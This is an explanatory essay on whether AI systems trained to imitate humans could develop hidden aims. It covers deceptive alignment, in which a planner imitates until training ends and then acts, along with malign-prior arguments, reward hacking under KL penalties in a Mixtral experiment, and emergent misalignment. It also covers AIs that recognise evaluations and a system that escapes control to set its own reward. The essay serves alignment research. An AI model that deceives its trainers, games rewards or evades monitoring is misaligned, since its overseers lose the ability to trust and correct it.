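Copying a dangerous person is a separate problem. One reader of Cohen and Hutter pointed out that some groups want most or all of humanity dead, and feared that an AI imitating them could become an extinction risk. Developers can avoid this by choosing carefully whom to copy, but that doesn't prevent the AI from acquiring an aim during training that the person it copies never had.

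Cohen and Hutter reject six arguments, most of which involve an imitator with aims of its own. They restate all six in their own words, partly because some of the originals are spread over many pages and leave gaps. They maintain that the originals are no stronger than the restatements at the points they dispute.

### Learned optimisers

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained the terms researchers use for this problem. He calls a learned optimiser a mesa-optimiser because it sits below the training process that produced it, and he describes "mesa" as a Greek prefix that means the opposite of "meta". The mesa-optimiser's goal is called the mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making that goal match what the training rewards.

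A learned optimiser isn't bad in itself. In an online discussion with Krueger, Cohen said that imitating humans ought to produce one, and that it should be weak, lazy and cautious because people are.

A participant in another online discussion suggested that a model may plan because it is imitating someone who plans, or may imitate because it has planned and worked out that imitation serves some goal. Only the second kind has aims of its own. The participant thought that existing language models strongly resembled the first kind, since people get much better planning from them by having them imitate a human planner than by giving them text they could predict only by solving a hard problem.

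Another participant in the discussion expected the second kind to appear eventually. A human brain takes a very long description, so a learner that favours short descriptions is strongly biased against representing one directly. A reasoner that understood evolution and culture could infer many features of brains from much less information, so it might be a more compact way to predict people. The participant suspected that such reasoning can't be fully separated from having goals. A critic replied that a search inside the model may be short to describe but slow to run, and that a network can do only limited computation for each prediction. Nobody could name a milestone that would show when the change was near.

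### A planner inside a predictor

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate a human doing mathematics or planning must contain the ability to do mathematics or to plan. In the full version of this argument, given by Cohen and Hutter, the planning part discovers that controlling people is the best way to achieve its goals, and takes control.

The first half of this is hard to dispute. But a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what each action does. Suppose an imitator has to predict how a manager would get some computers manufactured. Its planning routine receives that goal, with keystrokes as the available actions, and returns a series of emails and payments. The imitator uses this plan only to predict what the manager will type next, and nothing in the imitator sends the emails.

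The routine could cause harm directly if its available actions were writing values into the memory locations that hold its own answer, because finishing the plan would then carry it out. Cohen and Hutter point out that predicting a manager never requires the routine to work on that problem. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the model can plan, but doesn't show that this ability gives it a goal. The ability still matters, because the plan could be carried out if a user connects the model to an email account.

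Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an imitator could have a goal of its own, because very good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about. To predict the researcher's verdict, for example, a model might consider the third step of the proof or her grudge against the inventor. The part of the model that makes these choices aims at an accurate prediction. Like most goals, this one is easiest to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so a sufficiently capable part would try to get that control.

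Cohen and Hutter reply that the part needs some account of what its choices do. They say the simplest adequate account is that a choice affects the rest of the computation, which produces a prediction that is accurate or not. Nothing after that matters to the part's goal. A more complicated account adds that each choice changes the physical state of a computer on Earth, which might affect the outside world through some hardware flaw. The part has never observed such an effect, so it has no reason to adopt the more complicated account, and therefore no reason to look for a first opportunity to cause one.

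Someone might object that a model good enough to predict people already represents the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter answer that this representation would cover only what a part of the model actually does. To make a choice, that part would also need to predict what would happen if it did something else, which takes extra rules for how each option would change the outcome.

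The dispute depends on whether the part would ever treat its own choices as physical events. Doing so would never improve a prediction in ordinary imitation training. This reply is weaker for a model that has read thousands of pages about computer security, since it could learn about hardware flaws without ever having exploited one, although it would still have to apply what it read to itself.

An imitator could also get a goal from the text it is continuing. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the argument in a 2022 short story by the writer Gwern Branwen, an imitator comes to believe that its recent actions belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It continues the story, in which the AI takes over the world. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

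A user could easily write the opening of such a story on purpose. However, the human author whom the model imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the plan in the text will work only in the story. Internet access wouldn't make the plan succeed, just as it wouldn't if a person wrote the same story in an online document. This is a good reply as long as the model predicts a human author. It applies to extinction but not to smaller harms, because many human authors know enough to write a convincing lie or working malicious code.

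### Planning learned before its limits

Krueger's argument requires only that the model learn the researcher's way of planning slightly wrong. It does not depend on a strange prompt or a separate part of the model with its own goal. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, he gives the example of a person who plans over a limited period, or who can be satisfied with a limited amount of what she wants. An imitator might learn the planning without the limit. In the comments on the post, he added that a preference for simplicity favours something like a planning process over something like a lookup table, which lists what to do in each situation.

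The same behaviour also fits many combinations of goal and planning method. A chess player who makes a bad move may be trying to win and planning poorly, or trying to lose and planning well. An imitator can predict her recorded games equally well on either theory. But if its users then give it more time to think, its moves will get better under the first theory and worse under the second. The team would do something similar if it asked for a week of thought after training the imitator on hour-long reviews.

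Krueger listed several reasons why his worry might not matter. Small mistakes in the copy could be harmless, and designers could restrict the model to a kind that can't learn to plan. That restriction would make for a worse advisor, since it would also rule out an accurate copy of a researcher who plans. He also mentioned that the human may have information that the imitator lacks. If a phone call changed the researcher's mind about a method, a model with no record of the call has to account for her verdict in some other way.

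Cohen at first thought the worry was about human-like planning for a slightly wrong goal, which he didn't think could cause a catastrophe. Krueger clarified that he meant planning beyond human ability, which he presumed was simpler to describe than planning with all the human limits.

Cohen replied that the training data would immediately rule this out. If the researcher planned without limits, she would have done something drastic by now, such as taking over the world, but the recordings show nothing like that.

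This can require little data. Suppose the theory that she plans without limits is 40 bits shorter than the true theory, so it starts with about a trillion times as much weight. Suppose also that the true theory gives each of her recorded choices a probability of 0.9, while the other theory gives it 0.5. Each choice then multiplies the true theory's relative weight by 1.8. After 50 choices, that weight has grown by a factor of about six trillion, which puts the true theory ahead. Choices that both theories predict equally well don't help, so the recordings have to include situations where her limits make a difference.

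Krueger called Cohen's reply a very good argument and said he was still working out how decisive it was. But he had in mind a neural network, which doesn't keep a list of theories and weigh them against the evidence. He pictured it learning through a series of sudden insights, with some memorising in between. The network might learn to plan before it learned that people plan with shortcuts and restrictions, and the period between the two would be dangerous.

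In their later paper, Cohen and Hutter address a similar possibility, which they say shouldn't be attributed to Krueger. A messy learning system might settle on a wrong explanation that is close to the right one. They answer that training selects an explanation based on how well it fits the data, not how well similar explanations fit. If a small change would improve the explanation, an advanced learner will probably make it. This answer is about the result of training, while Krueger's concern was about what happens during training.

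The dangerous period may be fairly safe in practice if developers train only on recordings, because nobody carries out the network's predictions during such training. The computer compares them with what the researcher did and adjusts the network. Unlimited planning could then cause harm only if the developers stopped training too early, if it survived on subjects that the recordings rarely cover, or if the planner found a way to protect itself from correction. The argument therefore depends most on whether training removes unlimited planning everywhere, including on the unusual questions for which the team wants an advisor.

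### An explanation with someone inside it

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, a weighting known as the universal prior or Solomonoff prior. The predictor then discards programs whose output doesn't match the data so far.

A program that explains the researcher's keystrokes in the obvious way has to specify the laws of physics, where her keyboard is in all of space and time, and how to turn its movements into data. Christiano thought this was complicated enough to leave room for a shorter program. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates the same argument with Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Very rich patterns can develop from these rules,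 and intelligent beings might evolve in a universe with equally simple laws.

Some of these beings might realise that somebody elsewhere could be using programs like the one that contains them to make important decisions. They could work out which part of their universe a short program would be likely to read, and write a copy of somebody else's data there. The copy would be correct until a moment when a wrong prediction would benefit them. The team's imitator would then predict the researcher perfectly until it reviewed a method that the beings want people to adopt. The beings don't need to be strongly inclined to do this, because a plan that only one civilisation in a thousand would follow adds about 10 bits.

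Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings have to choose which data to copy. According to Christiano, the beings would pick at random from worlds that are important and open to manipulation. A rival program could pick from the same set of worlds without the beings, and it would never make a deliberate mistake. Cohen and Hutter think it would also be much shorter. Both programs still have to find the researcher's keyboard within the chosen world, so using the beings doesn't shorten that part of the program.

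In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Cohen estimated how many bits each part of the story would take. His first guess for the third row of the table was 40, but the table uses a lower figure he gave later in the exchange.

| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| Beings with goals evolve | 18 |
| The program has not yet produced any output | 18 |
| The beings guess correctly how to control the output | 25 |
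| They decide to copy data that matter to somebody else | 15 |
| They decide to insert a harmful mistake later | 5 |
| **Total with beings** | **81** |
| **The rival program without beings** | **30** |

A difference of 51 bits gives the rival program about two quadrillion times as much starting weight. But Cohen's estimates were very uncertain. At the ends of his ranges that most favour Christiano, the beings would need 44 bits and the rival program 100, which would reverse the result. Cohen noted that the ranges were correlated, so this combination is less likely than it might seem.

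Christiano thought the comparison should be with a different program that searches many universes for a signal deliberately made easy to find. Such a program could skip much of what Cohen had counted. He thought it extremely likely that a deliberate signal is easier to specify than "a prediction that matters to somebody". Cohen agreed that the search would save a significant number of bits, but he tentatively guessed that the two descriptions were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Christiano was less sure whether advanced civilisations would want to do any of this.

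Cohen and Hutter also argue that if such beings were the simplest explanation of the data, people should believe that their own experiences are produced by such beings. Christiano had already answered a similar point in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He wrote that the simplest algorithm that predicts well on a given computer may work by reasoning about which parts of reality matter, but that this is no reason to think reality works that way.

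The argument depends on how short the explanation with beings is compared with its rivals, and nobody knows how to measure this. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers the argument possibly correct, rather than likely correct, for the advanced AI systems that people will build. A real network couldn't simulate a universe for billions of years to see who evolves in it. It would have to reason about such beings in the abstract, and those conclusions would then have to affect an ordinary review. The argument is therefore a weak reason to distrust today's language models, but a stronger reason not to trust an ideal predictor just because it is ideal.

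### A model that waits for the end of training

Hubinger and four colleagues set out the argument for deceptive alignment in 2019, and it can be applied to an imitator. Suppose that at some point in training the network contains a planner whose goal is to get as many methods approved as possible. If it approves a method that the researcher rejected, training will change its parameters, and perhaps its goal, but training will leave it mostly unchanged if it predicts her rejection. The planner therefore imitates her until training ends and then starts approving methods.

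To follow this strategy, the planner has to believe that it is part of a program running on a computer, that its answers in training affect how its parameters change, and that its later answers will affect the world. All three beliefs are true, which is one reason to think a capable model might form them.

Hubinger has also used a counting argument. Many goals would give a planner a reason to behave well in training, but few goals match what the developers want. If training produces one of these planners more or less at random, it will probably produce a deceptive one. Critics object that the number of possible goals is little help in predicting the result unless training is about equally likely to produce each of them.

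The 2019 paper claimed only that deceptive alignment could happen. Cohen and Hutter add that all its examples involve reinforcement learning, where a model's actions earn rewards, and that examples from one kind of training aren't evidence about another. They report that Hubinger believes the argument applies to any kind of machine learning.

They then dispute the three beliefs. A planner inside an imitator exists only because it helps to predict people. To do that, it needs no belief about what happens after the network has made its prediction and training has adjusted the parameters, or about which part of the world it is. Today's planning algorithms work without any model of what they are.

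This part of the reply is weaker for language models than for an imitator trained on a household's keystrokes. The web has many explanations of how developers train language models, and predicting those explanations requires some grasp of the process. A model can therefore learn the facts behind all three beliefs through ordinary training. It is still unclear whether any part of the model would use these facts to guide its own choices, since doing so wouldn't improve its predictions.

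### Whether training would wear away an idle planner

Cohen and Hutter also argue that a deceptive planner couldn't protect itself from training. To imitate the researcher well, the network must contain a part that works out what she would write. Throughout training, the planner's only important job is to let that part's answer through, which takes no intelligence. Training should therefore turn the planner into something that always lets the answer through, or reuse its parameters for something more helpful, such as spotting exceptions. Either change would destroy its ability to do anything else later.

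A simplified calculation shows where this argument is strong and where it is weaker. Let h be the probability that the imitating part gives to the word the researcher wrote next, and s the probability that the planner's preferred answer gives to it. If g is the share of the final answer that comes from the imitating part, the network's probability for the word is

P = g × h + (1 − g) × s.

Suppose h is 0.5 and s is 0.1. The training penalty is −log P, as for any language model. If the planner sets g to 0.99, the penalty is about 0.008 higher than at g = 1, so training pushes g upwards. At g = 0.9999, the penalty is only about 0.00008 higher. Training therefore discourages a planner that interferes a little, but it puts hardly any direct pressure on one that doesn't interfere at all.

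Hubinger's side could therefore answer that a perfectly idle planner might survive. If the part that recognises the end of training stays switched off throughout training, the penalty gives no information about how to change it. Other pressures may still remove the planner. Many developers shrink all of a network's parameters slightly at every step, so that only the useful ones stay large. If each step shrinks them by one part in 10,000, a parameter that nothing else maintains falls below 1% of its original size after 50,000 steps. The network may also need the planner's parameters for other tasks, though this pressure would be weaker in a network with plenty of unused parameters.

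Another possible answer is that most of the planner would be in constant use during training, because the network would also use it to imitate a researcher's planning. Only the goal that differs from the researcher's and the rule for when to act on it would go unused, and these might take up very little of the network.

Cohen and Hutter consider the case where the planner lies entirely inside the imitating part. They compare it to a network that learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist in an audio recording. If training continues on pictures but not audio, the network will gradually lose the ability to identify artists as its parameters specialise in pictures. In the same way, parameters that serve both the imitation and the decision about whether to imitate should come to specialise in imitation.

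The comparison works well for long training, but it is less reassuring if the planner appears near the end, when few steps remain to remove it. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument isn't conclusive, and say they trust arguments more when they don't depend on how a particular network is built. Their claim to have cast serious doubt on the case for deceptive alignment in imitators seems fair. It depends mainly on the premise that training removes whatever doesn't help prediction. That is probably true in general, but a safety case for the team's advisor would need to establish how completely and how fast this happens.

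### What the replies take for granted

All six replies concern a model trained only to match human data, so they apply to a predictive model before reward training, not to the assistant most people use.

Even a model without any reward training may learn from AI systems as well as people, because recent web text includes a lot of AI writing. If some of those systems have aims of their own, the model can learn to reproduce the behaviour that follows from those aims without developing a planner itself.

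Most of the replies also assume that the model fits its data well, and training measures this as an average. If a model makes a terrible prediction for one token in a billion, with a penalty of 10 instead of the 1 a good prediction would get, its average penalty rises by only 0.000000009. In the discussion of his post, Krueger made a related point about learners that developers score only on their current prediction. Such a learner has no built-in reason to influence the world, and he thought there was some truth to the common view that this makes it safe. But he also thought this view could give people false confidence, since the learner may end up behaving as though it sought influence.

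### Looking for hidden aims

In experiments by Tice and colleagues, pretrained models made far fewer misaligned choices when their training text included stories about well-behaved AIs. One would expect this from a model that plays whichever AI character its training text has made likely. A model with a stable goal of its own might have changed less. But a deceptive planner would also choose the answer its training text favoured, so the result doesn't rule one out.

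A more direct test would give a pretrained model the same decision in many settings, varying whether the writer is the researcher, a rival of hers, a student or an AI. If the model only imitates, its choices should vary with the writer. A preference that stayed the same across writers, and that real people in those positions didn't share, would suggest that the model has an aim of its own. The testers could then repeat the experiment on the assistant made from the same model. If the preference appeared only in the assistant, the later training would probably be the cause.

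Researchers could also test whether a model's planning depends on imitating a person. They could give it the same problem in two forms, one asking for the next line of a student's step-by-step working and the other asking for the answer immediately. If the model does much better when it can imitate the student, its planning probably comes from imitation. If later models do equally well on both, their planning might no longer depend on having a person to imitate, though greater skill could also explain the result.

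Testers could look for deceptive alignment by varying whether the text suggests that training is still going on. They might ask for a review of the same method in two documents, one that seems to come from the training data and one that mentions events after the model's training ended. A large difference between the reviews could be a sign of deception, but accurate imitation of a human reviewer could also produce one, because the reviewer's opinion might change with the date.

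A test that finds no hidden aim is much harder to interpret than one that finds one. If 3,000 independent answers show no sign of a hidden aim, testers can be 95% confident that such an aim affects fewer than about one answer in 1,000. Reaching the same confidence for a rate of one in a million takes about three million answers. These figures assume that the test questions are like those asked in use. A planner that waits for a particular opportunity could pass any number of tests that don't contain it.

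The model might also recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can now detect when they are being evaluated, and possibly when they are being trained, and can adjust their behaviour in response. A deceptive planner would need to recognise training, among other things, though this ability doesn't itself give a model a reason to deceive. It also weakens any test that relies on the model not knowing it is being tested.

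Testers who could read a network's internal workings could check whether anything in it represents the end of training and whether that affects its verdicts, without waiting for the right opportunity to arise. If the team lacked such tools, they could ask their emulation to review methods whose flaws they already know, including some that a system seeking influence would want people to adopt. A wrong verdict would be a warning, but a right one would show only that the emulation had answered that question as the researcher would.

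## What further training does to an imitator

If a team tests its emulation thoroughly and somebody then trains it further, the team has to redo most of the testing. Developers usually train such models further because an accurate predictor can be frustrating to use. For example, if the researcher it imitates would probably have left a proof unfinished, the model's best prediction is an unfinished proof.

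### Rewards and the penalty for straying

Reward training changes what counts as success. In RLHF, the score comes from a prediction of what human raters would prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result and give a score of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on these scores. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such rewards are one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant way to train large reasoning models after pretraining.

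In the most common version, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If two proofs out of eight are correct, those two become more likely and the other six less likely, without anyone having to show the model a correct proof.

The trouble is that a reward rarely captures everything its designers want. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded a simulated human figure for walking, and it learned a bizarre way of moving that scored well. Developers therefore often add a penalty for departing from the base policy, the imitative model that reward training starts from. The system then maximises

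average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy),

where β sets the price of departing. To calculate the KL divergence, take everything the new policy might do, divide the probability it gives each course of action by the probability the base policy gives it, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios, weighted by how often the new policy takes each course. The result is in units called nats.

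The hope is that a policy kept close to a human-like base will also act like a human. One contributor to the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* noticed that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score points, while language models seemed to do this much less often. He wondered whether training methods that keep each change small were part of the reason.

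One advantage of KL divergence over some other measures is that it gives an infinite penalty to any policy that might take an act to which the base policy gives zero probability. If developers instead let the new and base policies' probabilities for any outcome differ by at most 1%, then almost 1% of the time, the new policy could do something the researcher would never do, even if the base policy were a perfect copy of her.

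### What an unlikely act costs

Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of doing some act over the system's whole lifetime, such as advising the team to switch off its monitoring software. A new policy that is certain to do this, and otherwise behaves as the base policy would, has a total KL divergence from the base policy of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, over that lifetime. A policy that is less likely to do the act has a much smaller divergence.

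| How often the new policy does it | Total cost in nats |
|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 10% of the time | 1.1 |
| 50% of the time | 6.2 |
| Always | 13.8 |

Developers usually think about the penalty per token, which makes large totals look small. A system that writes a million tokens and diverges from its base policy by an average of 0.001 nats per token has a total divergence of 1,000 nats. That is enough for about 72 acts, each with a one-in-a-million probability under the base policy.

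Changing a verdict requires even less divergence from the base policy. If the base policy gives a 10% chance that the researcher would call the training method sound, a model that always calls it sound diverges by ln(10), or 2.3 nats. Spread over a review of 2,000 tokens, this is about 0.001 nats per token. A penalty could therefore preserve her style throughout the review but do little to stop its conclusion from changing. Another contributor to the same discussion had a similar intuition that the penalty mostly works sentence by sentence, so a model could write natural paragraphs that lead up to blatant cheating.

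### Why more human data does not close the gap

If the researcher would never advise switching off the monitoring, penalising the AI for departing from her behaviour would rule out that advice. But developers can only measure departures from an imitation of her, which leaves uncertainty about what she would never do.

Imitation training reduces KL(researcher ‖ copy), which mainly requires the copy to assign high probability to what the researcher does. If the copy also assigns a 1% probability to an act she would never take, that adds only 0.01 nats to its error. A reward-trained policy that matches the copy exactly, including taking that act 1% of the time, incurs no penalty for diverging from the copy, but KL(policy ‖ researcher) is infinite.

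Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this problem is worst in new situations. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator like the predictor in Christiano's argument, where each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. Suppose something happens for the first time. Then for any target score below the best achievable, some policy π exceeds the target and satisfies

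KL(π ‖ imitator) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ),

measured in bits, each worth about 0.69 nats.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K(…) | The length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises something |
| U | The goal, which scores a whole history from 0 to 1, for example by its total reward |
| E | The event that has just happened for the first time |
| v | The target score |
| ξ | The probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far |
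| d | A small constant for the code that searches for a good policy |

The last of the K terms is there because the search needs a stopping condition. One can often adjust v slightly to make the product a simple number, though this may worsen the score.

The proof pairs each explanation of the researcher with a twin, a program that makes exactly the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that she will follow a high-scoring policy. The twin needs only a little extra code to recognise E, define the goal and run the search. The extra length is at most the sum on the right of the formula. If that sum is Δ bits, the twin's starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.

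Until E happens, the twins fit the recordings exactly as well as the originals, so the recordings can't reduce their share. Once E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and each predicts the high-scoring policy. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it, so the divergence stays below Δ bits.

If Δ were 20 bits, the twins' share would be about one in a million, as in the example of the monitoring software. A real search program would be longer, but even at 1,000 bits the divergence from the base policy would be about 690 nats, less than the million-token system in that example was allowed. A system could also imitate the base policy indefinitely without adding to its divergence, and save all the divergence it is allowed for the first suitable event.

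Neither the amount of human data nor the researcher's character appears in the bound. More data helps only because simple events get used up, so the simplest new event takes longer to describe. The paper proves that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit, partly because reaching a particular step counts as an event, and some enormous step numbers have very short descriptions. A system with a limited lifetime might never reach those steps, so this part of the result sounds worse than it is. Still, developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

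The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Such a policy is dangerous only if a nearly perfect score requires bad behaviour. The paper considers a system that could permanently get the maximum reward only by escaping human control and setting the reward itself, and it assumes the system is clever enough to recognise this. Real networks are not ideal imitators, but the paper suggests that learners may come to share the ideal imitator's weakness as they become more careful and open-minded.

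*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a different way the penalty can fail, when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose it mistakenly gives a billion points to a string of nonsense that the base policy would write once in a trillion answers. A policy that writes it once in a million answers gains 1,000 points on average while diverging from the base policy by about 0.00001 nats, even if its other answers are no better. Capping the reward prevents this failure but not the one in the theorem, where scores already lie between 0 and 1.

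### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and his coauthors then looked for the same pattern in a real language model. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which had learned only to predict text, to write a conversation between a teacher and a student. A second system, which started out imitating Mixtral, was trained with rewards to write the teacher's lines. After each exchange, a small sentiment model scored how positive the student's reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

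The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a good setting. Either the system found a high-scoring strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so large that the system learned nothing. They therefore capped the system's total divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They trained three systems with the 20-nat cap and four with the 10-nat cap, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

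The teacher learned to say nothing. The student usually answered an empty line with another empty line, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, worth 0.5. Short exchanges also left room for more of them, which raised the total reward. The system used much of its budget early on to start the silence. After that, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to continued silence, so staying quiet used almost none of the budget. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted in still more exchanges. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this switch, and the teacher was silent less consistently.

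A budget of 10 nats is enough for a system to always do something that the base policy would do in about one of every 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the system stayed within 10 nats of the base policy but moved more than 10 nats away from the people it had learned from.

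Doubling the length of the conversations without raising the budget halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often. A low average divergence per token therefore did not guarantee human-like behaviour. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

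This result is good evidence that a simple, unlikely habit can be an easy way to exploit a reward, but it is less direct evidence for the theorem. Silence is simple for reasons that have little to do with its high score, so the experiment did not test the claim that the best-scoring policies have short descriptions. The reward was also too crude for anyone to use for a real tutor, and the harm was a rude teacher. One commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the result to the tiny changes that make an image classifier mislabel a picture. In both cases, a search finds an error that is close to normal data but would almost never appear in ordinary use.

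### A more cautious base policy

The paper's proposed repair is to replace the base policy with the imitator of Cohen and colleagues, which asks a human for help when its serious candidate models disagree. As long as the true model of the demonstrator remains among its candidates, that imitator never gives an act a higher probability than she does. A policy therefore diverges from the demonstrator no more than it diverges from the imitator, so if developers keep it within 10 nats of the imitator, it is also within 10 nats of her.

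Suppose one candidate model assigns a probability of zero to the advice about the monitoring software, and the others assign it one in a million. The cautious imitator uses the lowest figure, so the advice now carries an infinite penalty and the reward-trained system can't give it. In the paper's words, this replaces "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

But if the researcher herself would give the bad advice once in a million times, 13.8 nats of divergence is enough to make even a perfect copy of her give it every time. Developers would also have to set a low limit on the total divergence.

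A small budget limits how much reward training can improve the advisor. The cautious imitator may also give such low probabilities that no policy is close to it, and then the system must stop and call the researcher. The paper claims to offer a route to a decently superhuman system that avoids catastrophe, not to the best possible performance. The imitator is impractical to build exactly. Training several language models and taking the lowest probability any of them gives might come close, but the researchers are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe could happen, since all the models might miss the same possibility.

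Commenters disagreed about whether a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour can give people what they want from a very capable system. One thought the plan would work only until somebody wanted an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People can recognise that a cure for malaria is good even if they wouldn't have thought of any of the steps towards it. Another replied that rewards may be no easier to extend to new situations than a sense of normal behaviour. The first objection is serious for an advisor, since the most valuable review might use an argument that the researcher would never have found.

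Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* claims that all cutting-edge language models are held close to a predictive base policy. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report that the developers of two strong open reasoning systems, DAPO and Oat-Zero, removed the penalty to avoid restricting learning. A team that buys an advisor can't assume it was trained with one.

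### New ability or better use of old ability

How far reward training takes a model from its human sources also depends on whether the training creates new abilities or brings out ones that pretraining already supplied. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try will usually fail the first time, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 tries.

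Researchers compared base models with reward-trained versions of them on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The reward-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

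A model can reason badly and still guess the right number, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems that the models solved. On one test, the base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved. The base model also gave fairly high probabilities to the reward-trained model's answers. The researchers concluded that reward training had made good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds of it, and had lost some solutions.

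Adding a weak KL penalty didn't change single-attempt success, but it greatly reduced the share of problems that the model could solve within 128 attempts. In this experiment at least, the penalty didn't preserve the base policy's range.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Reward training can commit the model to one approach and remove a rarer one that would have worked. The paper proposes a remedy that protects those rare solutions, but doesn't claim that the remedy finds new ones.

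*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the idea that the base model sets a fixed limit on what further training can achieve. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they get the same score, so standard training methods can't learn from problems the model never solves. The paper argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this and extend what the model can solve.

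The two results are compatible, because Yue and colleagues tested the methods that were common in early 2025, on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and left open whether more training would eventually beat the base models. Their results still count against relying on a human-level ceiling, because a base model that looks mediocre in single answers may already be able to produce much better ones, and reward training can make those answers routine.

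Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns to copy the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. An imitator whose training data includes another system's writing can therefore acquire abilities which that system gained from reward training.

Repeated attempts are much less useful to the alignment team because its question has no answer key. If a base model produces one excellent review in 200, somebody has to find it. Reward training would help with this only if the rewards distinguished excellent reviews from the rest, and ratings from busy users probably don't.

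### Narrow training that changes the whole character

Further training can also change a model in ways that have nothing to do with the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also began to give violent advice, praise Nazi ideology and claim that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

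Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, such as to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the apparent intention behind the examples matters. Someone who secretly gives insecure code to a person asking for help is probably malicious, and the model seems to have learned to write as such a person in general.

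Other data can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues produced it with number sequences generated by a model instructed to be evil, though mainly when the test questions resembled the training format. Other groups produced it with bad medical advice and with examples of cheating to earn a reward. The cheating examples matter most for reward training, which reinforces cheating when a model finds a way to do it.

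The training here used only imitation of written examples, with no reward, so the result is a problem even for teams that adapt an emulation without rewards. If a team fine-tuned its model on thousands of reviews that left out known flaws, the model might become careless or dishonest about other things too. This may not show up in ordinary tests, because Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request.

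The researchers also found the effect in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. After training on code, the model answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a small web program. The version trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, while the version trained on secure code did not. The insecure-code version also gave them more often than a model that had already been through assistant training. The effect therefore does not require earlier assistant training.

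Stopping the training early seems unlikely to fix the problem, because the model kept getting better at the task after the misalignment had begun to appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers might be able to use this to choose which questions to recheck first.

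None of this shows that the models had a hidden goal. Betley and colleagues describe the bad behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and it varied a good deal between questions. This looks more like a change in whom the model imitates than like long-term planning. But an advisor that starts imitating someone malicious is useless even if it has no hidden goal.

### Current systems as evidence about imitation

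Some AI systems in 2026 outperform human experts on hard tests, and some have broken their operators' rules. Their developers trained them with rewards, so neither fact settles what a pure imitator would do.

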